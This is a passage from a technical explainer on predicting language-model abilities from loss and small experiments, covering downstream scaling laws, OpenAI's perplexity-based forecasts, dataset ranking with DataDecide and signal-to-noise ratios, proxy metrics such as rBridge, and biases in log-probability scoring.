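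Krajewski and colleagues also report that their law extrapolates better than the two-step method, which they attribute to compounding errors in the latter. The number of fitted constants probably matters too. A power law with a floor has three and an S-curve has up to four, so the two-step method may fit seven constants where the direct law fits two. With data from only a few dozen small models, the extra constants can make predictions less accurate.

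They extended the law in two directions. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average relative error of 6.4% on runs that were either large or heavily overtrained. For programming tasks, they added the number of attempts:

$$\ln(-\ln Q)=\ln A+\alpha\ln C+\beta\ln k+\delta\,\ln C\,\ln k.$$

In this equation, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative when more compute and more attempts help. The last term lets extra attempts help large models more than small ones, as they did on HumanEval. The average relative error outside the fitted range was 7.9%.

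None of the laws has a floor, so each implies that a model with unlimited compute would get every question right. The Pythia fits imply the opposite for a single attempt on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues give a version with a lower ceiling on accuracy for benchmarks where some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer on file.

The fits also leave out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This makes statistical sense because small differences in accuracy near chance produce large changes in $-\ln Q'$. On a four-option test, moving from 26% to 27% changes it by 0.69, while moving from 80% to 81% changes it by 0.02. A law fitted on this scale to scores near chance would mostly follow noise.

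But jumps in accuracy also begin in that range. If all of a developer's small models score between 25% and 30%, the direct law has no data, so the developer can't use it to predict when accuracy will start to rise. The law forecasts how an ability will continue to improve once it has appeared. The two-step method can at least use the discarded models' log-probabilities. The extrapolation to 6.7 times the compute is also much smaller than the one in the GPT-4 forecast.

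### How often a simple law fits

Published forecasts may give too favorable a picture if researchers tend to choose benchmarks that behave well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had used in an earlier study and checked each one. They looked for a relationship of the form

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b,$$

where $y$ is the task score and $x$ is the loss on a validation text, which is text that the model hasn't trained on. On a suitably stretched axis, this is a straight line.

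Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a line closely. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Some of these 28 were well-known benchmarks.

Some of that 61% of tasks may still be predictable. The formula can't describe a flat stretch followed by a rise and a plateau, but an S-curve can. Lourie and colleagues argue that such curves are hard to extrapolate, as the three S-curves in the earlier table also suggest. A task can also lack a trend simply because the models are too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one collection of models showed no trend, while another with a wider range of losses did.

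Gadre and colleagues had found a close relationship between a model's loss and its average error over many tasks. Both findings can be right, because the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel in an average. A developer can therefore predict whether a model will be better in general more reliably than whether it will pass a particular test.

The relationship between loss and benchmark scores depended on the choice of validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the HellaSwag scores of both groups fell on the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag than the RedPajama models at the same loss. C4 is web text, so models trained on it are probably poor at predicting code, and their high loss on code is a poor guide to how well they finish an everyday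 story. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which training data seemed better.

The experimental setup also affected the results. A later study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues shared ten tasks with Gadre and colleagues' work. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell across Gadre's models but followed a clean curve across Magnusson's. The studies used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre's gave fewer answer options. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a law that fit a benchmark in one laboratory will fit it in another.

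### Finding the curve in small models

Some irregularity comes from how developers train their small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) covers the first step of a forecast, predicting loss from model size and data. Researchers had often found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie's team fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million.

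The result depended above all on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When the team tried four combinations of settings for each model size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters, which researchers have argued about for years, made little difference.

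Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought the loss to within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of getting at least one within this range for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Poor settings therefore inflate the small models' losses more often, which can make a curve through the results too steep or too ragged to use.

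This is encouraging for patient forecasters, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. It also suggests that some of the irregular curves in the literature come from poor tuning. But the team warns against reading precise numbers off an extrapolated curve, because small errors in the fit grow the further the curve is extended.

For the second step, from loss to abilities, the team relies on a finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. The team calls this the perplexity–capability correspondence. It can hold even if no one knows beforehand which abilities go with a given loss. If a new design reaches a lower loss on the same data, a developer can expect it to be more capable, but can't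 say whether it will solve a particular kind of problem.

### What falling loss implies about abilities

The same distinction applies to the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of text, and argues that the rest of AI development mostly harnesses the intelligence this produces. A model that predicts text well can compress it well, because text to which the model assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to encode.

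There is good evidence that log-probabilities and benchmark scores are broadly linked. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues plotted the average benchmark scores of many language models against the number of bits per character each model needed to encode a text, and the points lay close to a straight line. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks people's experience of using the models.

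Small changes in loss can greatly change the probability a model gives to a long text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At a loss of 0.91, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 0.40, and at 0.76 it is about 0.47. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies the probability of the whole text by about $10^{65}$.

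Neither formulation would have told anyone in 2023 that a model would produce new mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Developers found that out by training the model. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's post does predict that further transformative capabilities will come at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't name them, which makes the prediction harder to test.

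The opposite problem is that abilities can improve a great deal while the loss barely changes. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

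A curve that converts loss into ability therefore goes out of date. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The measure of ability was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale. Ivanov fitted

$$\text{ECI}=a-bL+ct,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the pretrained model, adjusted for the tokenizer, and $t$ is the release date of the finished one. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would have gone unnoticed by someone who watched only the loss.

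A forecaster using a link fitted in January 2025 would therefore have predicted a score about 10 points too low for a model released 18 months later, even knowing its loss exactly. The sample is small, at nineteen models, and newer models also tend to have lower losses, so the effect of release date is hard to separate from that of loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

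The drift also matters for a use of loss that Pachocki has in mind. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate applied to those companies, a cap on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's related concerns that companies under a cap would push reinforcement learning harder and use the time to find better training methods. A company could also game the measure. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite loss on ordinary text.

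Loss and measured ability have started improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four capability measures began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate throughout. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026, but two broad capability indices, including the ECI, stayed on their existing trends.

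METR offered a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures on December 5, 2026, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss can't measure this difference because it scores one token at a time on text the model didn't write. Pachocki's post likewise notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

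It is also uncertain how long the loss will keep falling at the new rate. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test text is small. Another worry is that the text is code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov's results weaken this worry somewhat, since measuring loss on code, web pages or other text made little difference for the open models.

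gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the acceleration but gives it an ordinary cause. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve is a backlog clearing, and the pace should slow when it is gone. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. A great deal depends on it for anyone who extrapolates the curve. To get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, would take about five months at the rate since February 2026 and more than three years at the rate before.

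## Comparing models with small experiments

A developer choosing between two training datasets needs to know which one will give a large model the higher score, but not what that score will be. Suppose large models trained on the two datasets would score 70% and 73%. Forecasts of 60% and 62% would still rank the datasets correctly, because most of the error is common to both. Forecasts of 71.6% and 71.4% would each be off by only 1.6 points, but would lead the developer to choose the worse dataset.

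*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) points out that developers who use small models to rank datasets train a full-size model only on the top-ranked dataset, so they never learn whether a rejected dataset would have been better. Testing the ranking requires training full-size models on the rejected datasets too.

### Signal and noise

Suppose someone has done that for four datasets:

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
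|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 52% |
| B | 33% | 55% |
| C | 34% | 54% |
| D | 30% | 50% |

Four datasets make six pairs, and the small models rank five of them correctly, so decision accuracy is 0.83. They rank B and C in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on them would pick C and lose one point. Decision accuracy counts that mistake the same as one that loses ten points.

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know beforehand which benchmarks can be trusted for such decisions. They define the signal of a benchmark as the largest difference between any two models, divided by the average score:

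$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|s_j-s_k|}{\bar s}.$$

The noise is how much one model's score $c_i$ fluctuates over its last $n$ checkpoints, which are versions saved during training:

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{\bar c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar c)^2}.$$

In the example, the small models' signal is (34 − 30)/32 = 0.125. If the model trained on dataset A scored 30%, 32%, 31.5%, 30.5% and 31% at its last five checkpoints, its noise is 0.79/31 = 0.0255, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 4.9. Dividing by the averages lets us compare scores in different units, such as accuracy and bits per byte.

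The noise can be as large as the differences that developers care about. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 such models that differed only in their initial weights or in the order of the training data. Benchmarks that fluctuated a lot between checkpoints also did so between these runs, so a developer can estimate the noise from the checkpoints of a single run.

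Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. For example, a four-point spread between datasets is enough to tell them apart if scores fluctuate by half a point, but not if they fluctuate by five.

More questions don't always make a benchmark better for comparing models. A synthetic benchmark with over 30,000 questions was among the noisier ones, while 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the whole test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. (The gain may be slightly overstated if the same models were used to pick the subjects and to test them.) Some of the low-ratio subjects seem to be badly made. Ten of the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios were also among the 20 in which earlier work had found errors in at least 5% of the questions.

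### Bits per byte against the usual scores

The table shows how decision accuracy and forecast error changed on some of Heineman and colleagues' 30 benchmarks when they replaced the usual score with bits per byte. They measured decision accuracy by using models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with a billion, and forecast error by using models with up to about a billion parameters to predict the score of a model with 13 billion.

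| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 39% → 5.9% |
| MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 12% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 24% → 1.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 → 25.1 | 74% → 96% | 9.2% → 7.9% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 69% → 66% | 3.6% → 5.9% |
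| BoolQ | 1.5 → 64.8 | 48% → 62% | 5.1% → 6.6% |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 28% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 19% |

The paper reports that decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks and forecast error fell on 73%. The 90% includes two exact ties, so it slightly overstates how often accuracy improved.

The 300 pairs come from 25 datasets, so they aren't 300 independent tests. Putting 25 datasets in random order gives a decision accuracy of 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The usual scores on GSM8K and MATH therefore did no better than guessing, while accuracies of 77% and 90% are far too high to be luck. The improvement on SQuAD, from 60% to 62%, could easily be chance.

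Forecasts got worse on SQuAD and Jeopardy, at least in relative terms, partly because the correct answers on these benchmarks have very few bits per byte, so a small miss is a large fraction of the total. In another fit from the same paper, the forecast for SQuAD missed by about 0.05 bits per byte, which was about a third of the measured value of 0.15. The same miss on MMLU, where the value is about 0.75, would have been a relative error of about 7%.

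CommonsenseQA and BoolQ show the limits of the signal-to-noise ratio. With bits per byte, BoolQ has one of the highest ratios in the table and one of the lowest decision accuracies. A high ratio means that the differences between datasets are larger than the random fluctuations at one model size, but the datasets may rank differently at another size. If the ratio is high and decision accuracy is low, the ranking has probably changed because of model size rather than noise, and measuring the small models more precisely won't help.

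Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints can reduce the noise further without changing the metric or requiring extra training. When Heineman and colleagues did this, decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%.

### Why two studies disagree about mathematics

The models in these comparisons come from DataDecide, for which Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to about a billion parameters, and three random seeds. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter. To decide which datasets were better, they averaged the accuracy of the three largest models trained on each dataset, mostly over ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

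Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of dataset pairs correctly, using roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the large models. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of extrapolating a scaling curve for each dataset, and none did better for the same compute. A curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but fitting errors seem to have cancelled that advantage.

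Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer helped most with the smallest models. With 0.01% of the large models' compute, which is about what a 10-million-parameter model takes, such scores got more than 80% of the pairs right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, HumanEval and MBPP. The two coding benchmarks gained the most. Magnusson and colleagues describe decision accuracy with the usual score as trivial, and answer probability raised it to about 80%. (Heineman and colleagues got 68% and 74% with the usual scores of 150-million-parameter models, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.)

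On GSM8K and MATH, however, comparing models by answer probability was about as accurate as guessing. This seems to contradict Heineman and colleagues, who report 77% and 90% accuracy for bits per byte on the same two benchmarks, with models trained on the same 25 datasets.

The explanation is that the two studies ranked the large models differently. Magnusson and colleagues changed the score only for the small models and ranked the large ones by how many problems they solved. Heineman and colleagues used the same score for small and large models. Their formula for decision accuracy has a single benchmark score, and their detailed results list bits per byte and the usual score as separate experiments. So the 77% on GSM8K measures how well small models predict which large models will give the reference solutions a higher probability, not which will solve more problems.

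Magnusson and colleagues confirmed this themselves. When they ranked the large models by answer probability as well, decision accuracy on both mathematics benchmarks rose above 80%. The two studies' results are therefore consistent, but Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target in this way is justified.

The failure on mathematics doesn't prove that answer probability is a bad guide to mathematical ability. The large models have only about a billion parameters and solve very few of these problems, so their ranking is unreliable. If two of them had true success rates of 1.0% and 1.2% on GSM8K, the better one would score higher on a test of 1,319 problems only about two times in three. No small-model score can reliably predict a ranking this close to random. Larger target models would settle the question, but training 25 of them is expensive.

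The same caution applies to every bits-per-byte figure in the table above, including the forecast errors, which are errors in predicting bits per byte, not accuracy. For code, DataDecide also compares the large models by whether their code passes tests. Decision accuracy is then about 80% instead of 95%, which is still far better than guessing.

### Where accuracy overtakes likelihood

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, answer probability lost its advantage as the small models grew. For some tasks, its decision accuracy stayed flat while the decision accuracy of the accuracy metric rose. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the large models' compute, accuracy tended to do better, and answer probability sometimes got worse. Choice-normalized probability, which also depends on the wrong options, gave results much like those of accuracy.

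Bias and noise can explain this. Suppose models trained on dataset X reach 60% accuracy and models trained on dataset Y reach 59%, but the Y models give a higher probability to right and wrong answers alike. Answer probability will favor Y at every model size, however precisely it is measured. Accuracy will favor X once the noise is low enough. It picks X about 60% of the time if the measured difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and 98% of the time if the standard deviation is half a point. A steady but biased score is therefore the better choice only while the alternative is mostly noise.

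Another DataDecide result suggests a source of the bias. The summed probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted the better dataset about as well as the probability of the right option alone. This sum does not show whether a model can tell the options apart. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the subject the model has seen. If so, a likelihood score from a tiny model mainly identifies datasets with relevant material, which is useful for choosing data but does not measure the model's ability to answer questions.

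Newer work from outside that research group supports these findings. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They looked for evaluation methods whose scores rise steadily during training, are well above chance, and rank models consistently across checkpoints. Answer probability and the answer-text format did best for the small models. For three larger models, accuracy and the letter format became increasingly competitive.

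These criteria reward consistency, but a biased score can also be consistent. Qian and colleagues didn't train larger models on the same datasets to check which ranking was right. That matters because reasonable-looking methods can disagree. In one of their examples, they ranked six Norwegian models by accuracy with answer texts and by answer probability with letters, and the two methods agreed on the order of only 3 of the 15 pairs. The dataset that came first under one method came last under the other, and two machine-translated datasets moved from the bottom to the top. The methods also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the tasks, so the disagreement can't be attributed entirely to the choice between accuracy and probability.

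*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, used bits per byte, a likelihood-based score, to compare training data in experiments with at most a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It used the standard scores for its main results. Before that, it examined 25 small models and 70 openly available ones to find the scale at which each benchmark becomes informative. It also used the signal-to-noise ratio to decide which benchmarks to drop or move out of the average, so that no single noisy benchmark would dominate it.

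A better metric can't correct for small training runs that rank datasets misleadingly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, finds that the ranking of datasets depends heavily on the small models' learning rate. When the small models used much lower learning rates than usual, their ranking correlated with the large models' ranking at above 0.92 in all three model designs tested. With standard learning rates, choosing the dataset that ranked first could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best choice. One possible reason is that a standard learning rate suits some datasets better than others, so the ranking partly reflects how well the learning rate fits each dataset.

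### Scoring a model on someone else's reasoning

For hard reasoning problems, the choice of text to score matters as much as the formula. A benchmark's official solution may be terse or oddly formatted, and a small model can give it a low probability for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with a method called rBridge, which measures the small model's loss on reasoning that a leading model wrote for each question. This loss averaged about 75% lower than the loss on the benchmarks' own answers across five benchmarks, which suggests that the leading model's text is closer to what the small model saw in training.

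rBridge then weights each token by how confident the leading model was when it wrote it:

$$\text{weighted loss}_i=-w_i\,\ln p_{\text{small}}(t_i).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the leading model's probability for the token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is meant to give more weight to tokens that the problem determines than to those that are a matter of style. Because the two models may split text into different tokens, Koh and colleagues first assign the probabilities to single letters, then average them within the small model's tokens. Suppose the leading model's probabilities range from 0.2 to 1.0. A number that it wrote with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.94, and a line break with probability 0.40 gets 0.25. If the small model gives both tokens a probability of 0.10, each has a loss of 2.30, but the number adds 2.16 to the score and the line break only 0.58.

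On the 25 datasets from DataDecide, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% using small models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Matching that accuracy with other scores took at least 100 times as much compute. This test ranked the large models by accuracy, which makes it more convincing than a comparison of likelihoods with likelihoods. But it covered only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because Koh and colleagues considered benchmarks such as MATH too noisy at this scale.

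For harder tasks, they followed a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model through training on the same data, and checked how well the small model's score matched the large model's results. Averaged over six benchmarks, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.30 when the small model's score was its accuracy or pass rate, 0.49 for the loss on the benchmarks' own answers, 0.867 for the loss on the leading model's reasoning, and 0.874 for rBridge. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.49 to 0.874 therefore came from measuring the loss on the leading model's reasoning instead of the benchmarks' answers, and very little came from rBridge's weights.

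This experiment is also an easier test to pass than it looks, because both models improve as they see more data. Any quantity that rises steadily during training, even the number of training tokens, will match the large model's results fairly well. A close fit therefore shows that the small model's score rises steadily, but not that it can be used to distinguish good datasets from bad ones.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also have models read expert solutions without writing anything, but they collect more than the loss. At each token they record ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was the model's first guess or among its top five, how far down the list it was, and how spread out the model's probabilities were. They average each statistic over the solution in eight ways:

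$$\Phi=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Here $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight, which can depend on how common the token is or how uncertain the model was. That gives 80 scores from a single pass through each solution.

The researchers tried to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Three other models wrote the expert solutions, some of which were wrong. The researchers used results from four benchmarks to choose or combine the scores, then tested the chosen or combined scores on the other two. They did this for all 15 possible splits.

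| Method | Average rank correlation with benchmark results |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The gap between 0.81 and 0.36 overstates the advantage of the statistics themselves. Unlike the web-text loss, the combination was fitted to benchmark results, and most of the models it ranked were also used to fit it. The single statistic is a fairer comparison, and its lead over the loss is much smaller, although the researchers used benchmark results to choose it too. The loss is at a further disadvantage if it is measured per token, because different model families use different tokenizers.

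Expert solutions alone don't explain the improvement, since the ordinary loss on them did even worse than the web-text loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The loss can be misleading. For example, suppose a solution has eight routine tokens and two decisive ones. One model gives the routine tokens a probability of 0.95 and the decisive ones 0.15, with a wrong token ranked above each decisive one. Another gives the routine tokens 0.60, because it would have phrased them differently, and the decisive ones 0.70. The first model has a lower average loss (0.42 versus 0.48), even though it would get both decisive tokens wrong. The first model's top guess is correct for 80% of the tokens, and the second's for 100%.

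Differences in phrasing probably matter more in this comparison than in the rBridge experiments. Koh and colleagues compared small models with a common design, whereas Patel and colleagues compared finished products whose developers had trained them to reason in different styles. A confident model has a high loss whenever an expert uses unexpected wording.

Patel and colleagues emphasize rare tokens. Nearly every model predicts punctuation and common words well, so models differ mainly on tokens like technical terms, variable names and key quantities. The statistic they selected most often was the share of first guesses that matched the expert, with each token weighted by 1 minus its frequency. But if frequency means a token's share of all tokens, even one that makes up 5% of the text gets a weight of 0.95, so the weighting has little effect. Most of the benefit would then come from counting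 guesses instead of adding up losses.

The combinations also use the model's uncertainty. One frequently selected statistic measures how spread out the probabilities are, giving extra weight to positions where the model is least sure. The researchers link these positions to "forking" tokens, where a line of reasoning can go in several directions. The best three-part combination, chosen with access to all the results, subtracts points for agreement on common tokens, so it rewards models for agreeing with the expert where agreement is hard.

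The method also works with the tiny models in DataDecide. With accuracy as the target, one of the 80 statistics got more than 85% of the pairs right using about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. Ranking by the small models' own accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute as that. The statistic was whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, this time weighted toward common tokens. Because it was the best of 80 on the same 25 datasets, it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

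A top-five score is all-or-nothing for each token, just as exact match is for a whole answer. It still gives a steady result, because a solution contains hundreds of tokens and a model can get some of them right long before it can solve the problem. Unlike rBridge, this score doesn't need the expert's probabilities, so the expert can be a person or a commercial model that provides only text.

These results don't yet give developers a tested way to choose training data for hard reasoning. DataDecide's main benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that don't require long solutions, and Patel and colleagues say that no comparable collection of models exists for reasoning tasks. Koh and colleagues came closest with a small experiment, in which they trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on two datasets. rBridge picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks, while the unweighted loss on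 the same reasoning picked it on four. On MATH, though, the two large models scored 2.8% and 3.6%, a difference of four problems out of 500.

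## What log-probability and generated-text scores each fail to measure

Log-probability scores suit small experiments because they are steady, but they can still be consistently wrong. Scores based on generated text are closer to what users get but have different errors. Either kind of error can bend a scaling curve or hide a real improvement if it shrinks or grows with model size.

### Many wordings of one answer

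*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that the most probable option isn't always the best guide to a model's knowledge, because a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. In one example, someone wants to submerge themselves in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A person picks the whirlpool bath. A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, and "whirlpool bath" can then end up with less probability than "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

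Surface form competition also distorts the log-probability of the right answer. Suppose a small model gives all correct wordings a total probability of 0.60, with half of that total on the reference wording. A larger model gives them 0.90, with only a fifth of that total on the reference wording. The log-probability of the reference wording falls from ln 0.30 = −1.20 to ln 0.18 = −1.71, although the larger model would write a correct answer much more often.

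Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can change which option wins. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the top two options, and $M$ the total for all listed options. All other strings share $1-M$. Even if every one of them were a synonym of the runner-up, the winner would stay ahead as long as

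$$1-M<p_1-p_2.$$

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, unlisted strings hold only 0.10. That is less than the lead of 0.20, so adding all of it to "puddle" would not change the model's choice. The unlisted probability is much more likely to be below the lead when the prompt lists the options, because the prompt then shows which strings count as answers. With listed options and two solved examples, competition from unlisted strings could have affected at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) on each of three datasets.

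The condition keeps the missing probability from changing which answer is chosen, but the log-probability can still be too low. If the missing 0.10 belongs to synonyms of "whirlpool bath", the log-probability is ln 0.55 = −0.60 when it should be ln 0.65 = −0.43.

Listing the options also led two models without instruction training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, to put more probability on those options but choose the correct one less often. More probability on the allowed answers therefore does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

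### Corrections for length and common answers

Dividing log-probability by length keeps short options from winning just because they are short, but the winner can depend on how the evaluator measures length. Suppose "zinc" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "KMnO4" is four tokens with a total of −3.2. "Zinc" wins on the raw score and per character (−0.50 against −0.64), but "KMnO4" wins per token (−0.8 against −2.0).

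Another correction, described earlier, subtracts the log-probability of the answer after a short neutral text such as "the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues proposed it to remedy surface form competition. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's accuracy changed with the correction used.

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Compared with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
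| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |

The best and worst methods differ by 9 to 25 points, and no method is best in every case. The neutral-text correction introduces its own bias by penalizing answers that fit many questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction helped when the prompt left out the options, but generally lowered accuracy for models that did better with the options listed.

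Developers disagree about the unit of length too. The Language Model Evaluation Harness reports one accuracy from raw scores and another from scores per character. It uses characters rather than tokens because token counts depend on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues reply that this is irrelevant to ranking the options for one model, since the tokenizer stays the same. They are right about ranking, but the tokenizer does matter when comparing log-probabilities between models.

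The best length correction can depend on the model's training. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, per-character scores often worked better than per-token scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, but models trained to write the answer's label often did better with per-token scores.

### High likelihood without skill

A model can give the right answer a high probability without using the question. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by scoring the options after neutral text alone, without the passage or question. On BoolQ, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got 62.2% this way, compared with 58.5% with the passage and question. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 37.8% without them. The 62.2% and 37.8% add up to 100% because one model always preferred "yes" and the other always preferred "no".

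Familiarity with a subject has a similar effect. The DataDecide experiments suggested that likelihood scores partly reflect how much related text a small model has read. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, models trained only to make correct answers more likely became somewhat better at ranking the options, but they remained far behind models trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The log-probability of the correct answer can therefore rise while the model gets little better at choosing between answers.

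The average log-probability is also sensitive to a few very unlikely answers, which is a particular problem when the answer key is wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, one with an incorrect reference answer. A small model has a log-probability of −1 on each good question and −60 on the bad one, for an average of −1.59. A larger model improves to −0.9 on each good question and correctly assigns the bad reference a lower log-probability, −75. Its average is −1.64, so it scores below the small model despite being more accurate.

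### Following a solution and finding one

When an evaluator scores a supplied solution, the model makes each prediction from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something different. Patel and colleagues consider this an advantage for predicting the abilities of small models, because a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow an expert's reasoning.

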